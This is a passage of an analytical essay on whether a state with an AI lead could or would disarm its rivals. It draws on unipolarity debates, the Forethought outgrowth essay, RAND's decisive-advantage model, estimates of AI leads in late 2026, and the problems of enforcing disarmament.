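Concessions on both sides would be fairer. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* refers to the psychologist Charles Osgood's 1962 idea of *graduated reciprocation*, in which one side makes a small concession, invites the other to match it, and continues if it does. Mazarr similarly wants the United States and China to begin with formal promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. He doesn't think the two countries trust each other enough for such promises to work alone, but they could build on them. A leading state might hand more chips to an escrow country each time its rival scrapped some missiles.

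For Korea, Pauly recommends combining reassurance with deterrence. This is easier to do with a rival that keeps a few weapons than with one that gives up all of them. Patell and Guest suggest that a deposit in escrow could hold the United States back for a fixed period while its rivals improved their own AI and restored some balance of power. The promise would be much easier to believe because it would only have to hold for that period. But a leader that wanted to disarm its rivals to stop them from catching up would have little reason to agree to this.

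## Does a unipolar lead last, and does disarming rivals make it last longer?

A superior state has much less reason to disarm its rivals if its lead would last anyway. The best modern evidence comes from the United States, which had no equal after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The United States left Russia and China armed, and its lead has lasted longer than some early predictions, but it is much smaller than it was.

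### Why American dominance outlived the predictions

In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), the political scientist Christopher Layne predicted that the American lead would give way to a world with several great powers between 2000 and 2010. He expected other countries to fear such concentrated power, however well the United States behaved, and to *balance* against it by building up their own forces or forming alliances. He also expected some of them to grow faster than the United States.

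William Wohlforth took the opposite view in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He thought the lead would last for decades because the United States was ahead in every kind of power at once, which made balancing against it too expensive to be worth trying. Geography also made balancing less likely. Earlier coalitions had formed against France, Germany and the Soviet Union, whose armies could march into neighbouring countries. Oceans separate the United States from the other great powers, so a country that armed itself to match the Americans would probably frighten its own neighbours first. Wohlforth thought the main threat to American dominance was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

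Events supported Wohlforth's argument for some years. By the time Brooks and Wohlforth wrote *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), Russia had declined further and Japan had stagnated, so the United States' lead over them had grown. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne replied that balancing could happen without a new great power or a military alliance. His example was *leash-slipping*, in which countries build up their strength so that they can act without American permission, even if they don't expect an American attack. This may be a real form of resistance, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary military spending.

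China's growth has since shrunk the lead far more than any alliance has. Its economy was about a ninth the size of America's in 1999 and is now around two-thirds, at market exchange rates. China also became a serious military rival without needing the world's best technology. A contributor to *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a debate in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that a country needs only a sufficient amount of "good enough" equipment. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips, so the contributor doubts that America's technological lead would decide a war between the two countries.

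Layne was right that differences in growth would erode the American lead, though he was wrong about the date and no great coalition formed. Taking away China's nuclear weapons in 1999 would have done little to prevent that erosion, because China caught up through its factories, universities and foreign trade. To preserve its lead, the United States would have had to restrict those as well.

### How the leader's behaviour affects its rivals

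In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro argues that a dominant state's strategy determines which wars it fights. Under *defensive dominance* it protects existing borders, alliances and the balance of power. Under *offensive dominance* it tries to change at least one of these in its favour. Under *disengagement* it leaves other regions alone.

Monteiro divides the other states into major powers, which can deter the leader, and minor powers, which can't. He counts every nuclear-armed country as a major power, including North Korea. Major powers usually accept the leader's position because the leader can't easily threaten their survival. Most minor powers accept it too, but a few have a bad relationship with the leader or one of its regional allies and don't trust the leader to leave them alone. During the Cold War, such a country could ask the other superpower for protection. In a unipolar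 world it has nobody to ask, so it has a strong reason to build nuclear weapons. The leader wants to stop it and may attack before the weapons are ready.

Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained after the 1991 Gulf War that "we don't have a patron anymore". In 2003, two weeks after Baghdad fell to American troops, North Korean officials told the United States that they had nuclear weapons. Monteiro predicted that the United States would use force against Iran's nuclear programme if necessary, and it did so fourteen years later.

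The record of wars is less convincing than these cases. Monteiro calculates that great powers spent 18% of their years at war from 1816 to 1945 and 16% during the Cold War, but that the United States spent 59% of its years at war from 1990 to 2011, or 13 of 22. Eleven of those 13 years come from the overlapping wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which followed a terrorist attack. With only one dominant state and four wars to study, nobody can separate the effects of unipolarity from those of American politics or bad luck.

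If Monteiro is right, trying to disarm rivals could shorten a lead. Each war against a minor power gives others a reason to arm faster, and the burden of the wars may eventually persuade the leader to withdraw. A leader that threatened to disarm the major powers would also remove their main reason for accepting its dominance. Monteiro expects regional wars to follow a withdrawal, and thinks the leader could avoid fighting wars itself only if it withdrew completely from every region, since a leader that withdrew only partly would still frighten countries that distrusted it.

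However, this reasoning applies only while other countries can resist. Monteiro says that a state able to destroy everyone else's nuclear weapons in a first strike might turn unipolarity into *hegemony*, in which one state controls how all the others behave abroad. He says his theory would then no longer apply.

### Could a country outgrow the rest of the world?

A leader might be able to make its lead permanent without disarming its rivals. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether the leading AI country could do this through economic growth alone.

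If two economies both grow by 3% a year, their relative size never changes. But if AI can do nearly all work, including physical work through robots, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output, which makes still more workers. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets bigger. Economists call this *superexponential growth*. The essay illustrates it with the formula

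*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the speed. Each economy's growth rate is *k* times its current size, so the larger one always grows faster. Suppose one country starts with an economy of 60, everyone else together has 40, they don't trade, and *k* is 0.0005. They begin by growing at 3% and 2% a year.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
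|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy has nearly tripled but has become almost irrelevant. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output a few months later, so it can apply only before growth reaches physical limits. Forethought estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of the world economy. It also notes that most economists don't expect AI to cause a large acceleration in growth.

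Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leader to outgrow the world. The United States has about 25% of world output, and if the countries producing the other 75% traded freely among themselves, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies, and the United States and its allies already have that much. The essay compares AI with the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output grew eightfold, and suggests that a similar rise would give the United States alone about 70%. Eight times 25% is more than total world output, so the comparison works only if the ratio of American to foreign output grows eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain also started with a very small share, which is easier to multiply.

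In *The US–Chinese power shift and the end of the Pax Americana* (2018), Layne calls 1945 America's first unipolar moment and notes that the country produced half of the world's output at the time. Its economy then grew at an ordinary rate, no faster than the rest of the world's. Other countries rebuilt, and the United States helped many of them because it wanted strong allies. A future dominant state might have the same reasons to help.

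No country is self-sufficient. Without the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing the most advanced chips, the United States would have to repeat years of engineering work. But if cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep the same share of world output, and an economy that doubled every few weeks would recover quickly. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off and negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

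The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology spreads. A country that is behind can copy inventions instead of making them, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. It can take robots apart, steal designs, or train its own AI on the output of foreign models. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, even the published graph of how performance improved with more computing made the method easier to reproduce. In the eighteenth century, Britain banned exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but Samuel Slater memorised the designs and took them to Rhode Island.

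The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by helping, for example, German factories make better robots. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. To prevent this, the government would have to ban profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese competitors.

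Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow everyone else only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. It might also come from a small group that had seized power at home.

A leader could make even a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country had 90% of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, and took 90% of it. Other countries could then copy all its technology and still never catch up. A country with 60% of world output might not be able to take much more than 60% of the solar system, because others would see what was at stake and object.

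The essay deliberately leaves out military intervention. A rival with nuclear weapons might sabotage the leader before falling too far behind, so an economic strategy would be peaceful only if the rival allowed it.

### Telling a temporary lead from a lasting one

RAND's idea of a decisive economic advantage comes from a model of these competing forces. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Copying and saturation tend to close the gaps. But the gaps can also widen, because using AI produces experience that improves it, better AI gets used more, and the income pays for more hardware.

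A head start is temporary if the forces closing the gaps are stronger than the feedback between them. In the simplest case, where hardware isn't scarce and investment responds quickly, let *c* be the rate at which the quality gap would close by itself and *d* the rate at which the gap in use would close. Let *β* be how strongly greater use improves quality, and *ρ* how strongly better quality increases use. The gaps grow when

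*β* × *ρ* > *c* × *d*.

If both gaps would close at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With *β* and *ρ* both at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.3, it is 0.09 and even a small lead grows. The size of the head start doesn't appear in the condition, so it doesn't determine whether the lead lasts.

A hardware shortage slows the leader down, but it may not help the follower, because a leader that spends its extra income on chips and power stations can turn the shortage into a barrier to the follower. The quality gap could also grow even without wider use, if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh what the follower gains from copying.

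Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with randomly chosen values. The gaps between leader and follower eventually closed in only about a fifth of them, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about half. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had little effect on whether the gaps closed. With fast investment, a three-month lead produced a hundredfold income gap in 46% of runs, compared with 62% for a two-year lead.

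These percentages reflect Sytsma's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Sytsma let the quality gap's own growth rate range evenly from −30% to +50% a year, so about five-eighths of the runs included the assumption that a technological lead reinforces itself. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included that assumption. Perhaps most usefully, 82 runs reached that gap without it, mostly through reinvestment in hardware. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore can't rule out a lasting economic lead, but should think it much less likely than the headline figures imply.

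In the model, a follower could also find it hard to recover. Sytsma simulated a broad attempt to slow the leader's research and access to hardware, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where AI wasn't accelerating its own progress, but in only about 12% where it was. Starting earlier helped more than making a stronger attempt later. If AI were accelerating its own progress, a follower couldn't count on peaceful measures once the gap was obvious, so it would have a reason to act while the evidence was still weak.

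### How large AI leads are in late 2026

The best publicly available Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best models that companies sell but don't release for download. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

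The real gap may be larger, because companies don't release all their models. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may have better unreleased models too, but outsiders know little about them. Keeping models internal also stops rivals from training on their output, so a lead might grow once companies stop selling their best systems.

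Progress is speeding up as well. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If the leader works at double speed and its rival reaches that speed three months later, the leader gains a lead equal to six months of progress at the old pace. For those three months to equal ten years of progress at the old pace, research would have to go forty times as fast.

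Chip controls could matter more than the lead in models. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. According to The Business Times, Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power. Even if China had equally good models, it could run fewer copies. A country might be three months behind in AI quality but years behind in how much AI it can use.

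None of this amounts to a decisive military advantage. Pimpale estimated that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build the means to disarm a nuclear rival. A rival three months behind would have similar AI for nearly all of that time. Mateusz, in a 2025 analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that the longer such a project takes, the more luck will affect who finishes first. But a three-month lead could grow much larger if research accelerated sharply or the leader cut its rival off from chips at the right time.

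### Does someone eventually use an advantage?

Even if no current lead is decisive, a later one may be. Some people therefore think rivalry between armed great powers can't go on forever. It would continue only if no state ever got far enough ahead to disarm the others, or if every state that did chose not to. That seems to require a lot of luck over centuries of fast technological progress. The alternatives to continued rivalry are a war that one side wins, or an agreement in which countries hand over their weapons to a shared authority.

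Suppose there are ten periods in which some state could safely disarm its rivals, and a 10% chance each time that it does. The chance that no state does so in any of the ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With fifty such periods, it would be about half a percent. The argument that some state will eventually disarm its rivals is therefore much stronger over the very long run than over the next few decades.

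Its weakness is that the chance may not stay the same, and the periods may not be independent. The table gives some other possibilities.

| Chance of using the advantage | Chance that restraint holds ten times |
|---|---|
| 10% each time | 35% |
| 10% at first, then half as much each time | 81% |
| Either always zero or always 20%, with even odds | 55% |
| 10% nine times, and 80% once | 8% |

The second row could apply if restraint became a habit, with the risk shrinking so quickly that rivalry might last forever. In the third row the average chance is still 10%, but nobody knows whether leaders would be willing to disarm their rivals at all. If ten periods passed peacefully, it would be about 90% likely that the true chance was zero. The last row allows for one advantage so large and so bloodless to use that few leaders would refuse it, like Bostrom's imagined button.

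The number of periods is also a guess. The United States had an atomic monopoly in the 1940s and perhaps the ability to destroy Russia's arsenal in 2006, but its leaders probably never believed they could disarm the Soviet Union or Russia safely. There may therefore be no case of a great power whose leaders believed they could safely disarm a rival. A state that used its advantage also might not end the rivalry, because the attempt could fail or leave a second rival armed.

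Bertrand Russell made a similar argument and was wrong. In 1951 he predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, human life would end, humanity would return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would have a monopoly on the major weapons of war. The United States was the strongest country in 2000, but Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

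Russell expected the hostility of the time to lead to war once both sides had plenty of bombs. Instead, most leaders came to see nuclear war as unwinnable. Missile defences never became good enough to change their minds, and in 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit them. Russell had lived through eighty years of major inventions and probably expected weapons to keep changing as fast as they had. If AI brings that pace back, one of the main reasons his forecast failed could disappear.

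A single failed forecast is fairly weak evidence, though. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 61% chance of getting through fifty years without one. Russell was clearly too confident, but the world may also have been somewhat lucky. Arguments like his seem to be bad at predicting when a rivalry will end, even if they are right that it probably won't last for thousands of years.

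### What disarming rivals would add

If the leader disarmed its rivals, nobody could attack it or retaliate against it. A rival that was catching up economically could no longer spend its new wealth on missiles. The leader could also enforce its rules on everyone else without risking its own cities.

But a disarmed country can still catch up economically. Japan and West Germany grew much faster than the United States for decades after 1945, partly because they spent so little on their armed forces. If a disarmed rival had half the leader's income and grew three percentage points faster each year, it would match the leader's income in about 23 years. It could then rearm quickly if the leader stopped monitoring it. To make its lead last, the leader would have to control its rivals' AI and much of their industry, which they would resent far more than losing their warheads.

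Disarmament matters less the further ahead the leader is. Mateusz argues that even an enormous technological gap may not let a state impose its will at an acceptable moral cost, and gives the example of the people of North Sentinel Island, who have stone-age technology and attack anyone who tries to make contact. India, which claims the island, also has no reason to take away their bows, because they threaten almost nobody. A leader whose defences could stop every missile might treat its rivals in the same way, unless they could build something worse, such as a biological weapon. Disarming rivals would help the leader most when its lead was narrow, but that is also when the attempt would be most dangerous.

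### What it would take to keep them disarmed

Rivals could always try to rebuild, so inspections would have to continue for as long as the leader wanted to keep its advantage. If 20 countries could build a dangerous weapon, and each had a 1% chance every year of starting a programme that inspectors missed, about ten hidden programmes would start over 50 years. To have a 90% chance of no hidden programmes in that time, the leader would have to reduce each country's annual chance to about 1 in 10,000.

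States have hidden very large weapons programmes. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspections. A stricter one would probably work better, but an inspector might still not recognise a kind of weapon nobody has built before.

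AI might do most of the monitoring, perhaps without showing people's private information to any human, but enforcers would still need the power to act on what the AI found. If a country could switch off the monitoring and defeat whoever came to restore it, disarmament would last only until that country decided to rearm. So the enforcers would have to be stronger than any army the disarmed countries could raise.

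Resentment would make disarmament harder to enforce. Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles depended on officers, industrialists and politicians who thought the treaty was unjust. People who felt humiliated by the rules would be more likely to protect a secret laboratory, and less likely to report it, than people who accepted them. The leading state could probably reduce resentment by sharing its wealth or applying the same rules to itself. But some people would object to foreign control however rich it made them, and later generations might not remember why their country had agreed to it.

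Voters in the leading country could also get tired of enforcement, as Americans did in Afghanistan. Automated enforcers would cost less and put fewer soldiers at risk, so the policy might last longer. They would also make it easier for a government to continue a policy that no longer had much purpose.

The leader would then have to control the enforcers. Their commander would have an armed force that no country could resist, including the leader's own. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and had no equal in the western Mediterranean afterwards, which made control of the army the main prize in Roman politics. Within sixty years a Roman general had marched his army on Rome, and in AD 69 armies put three new emperors in power.

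If machines did the enforcing and the government could change their orders, every new president or successful plotter would gain the power to threaten the world. If the orders were fixed permanently, nobody could correct a mistake, which is also the drawback of a foreclosure guarantee. Requiring several governments to agree to any change would be a compromise, though each would need a way to stop the others from cheating.
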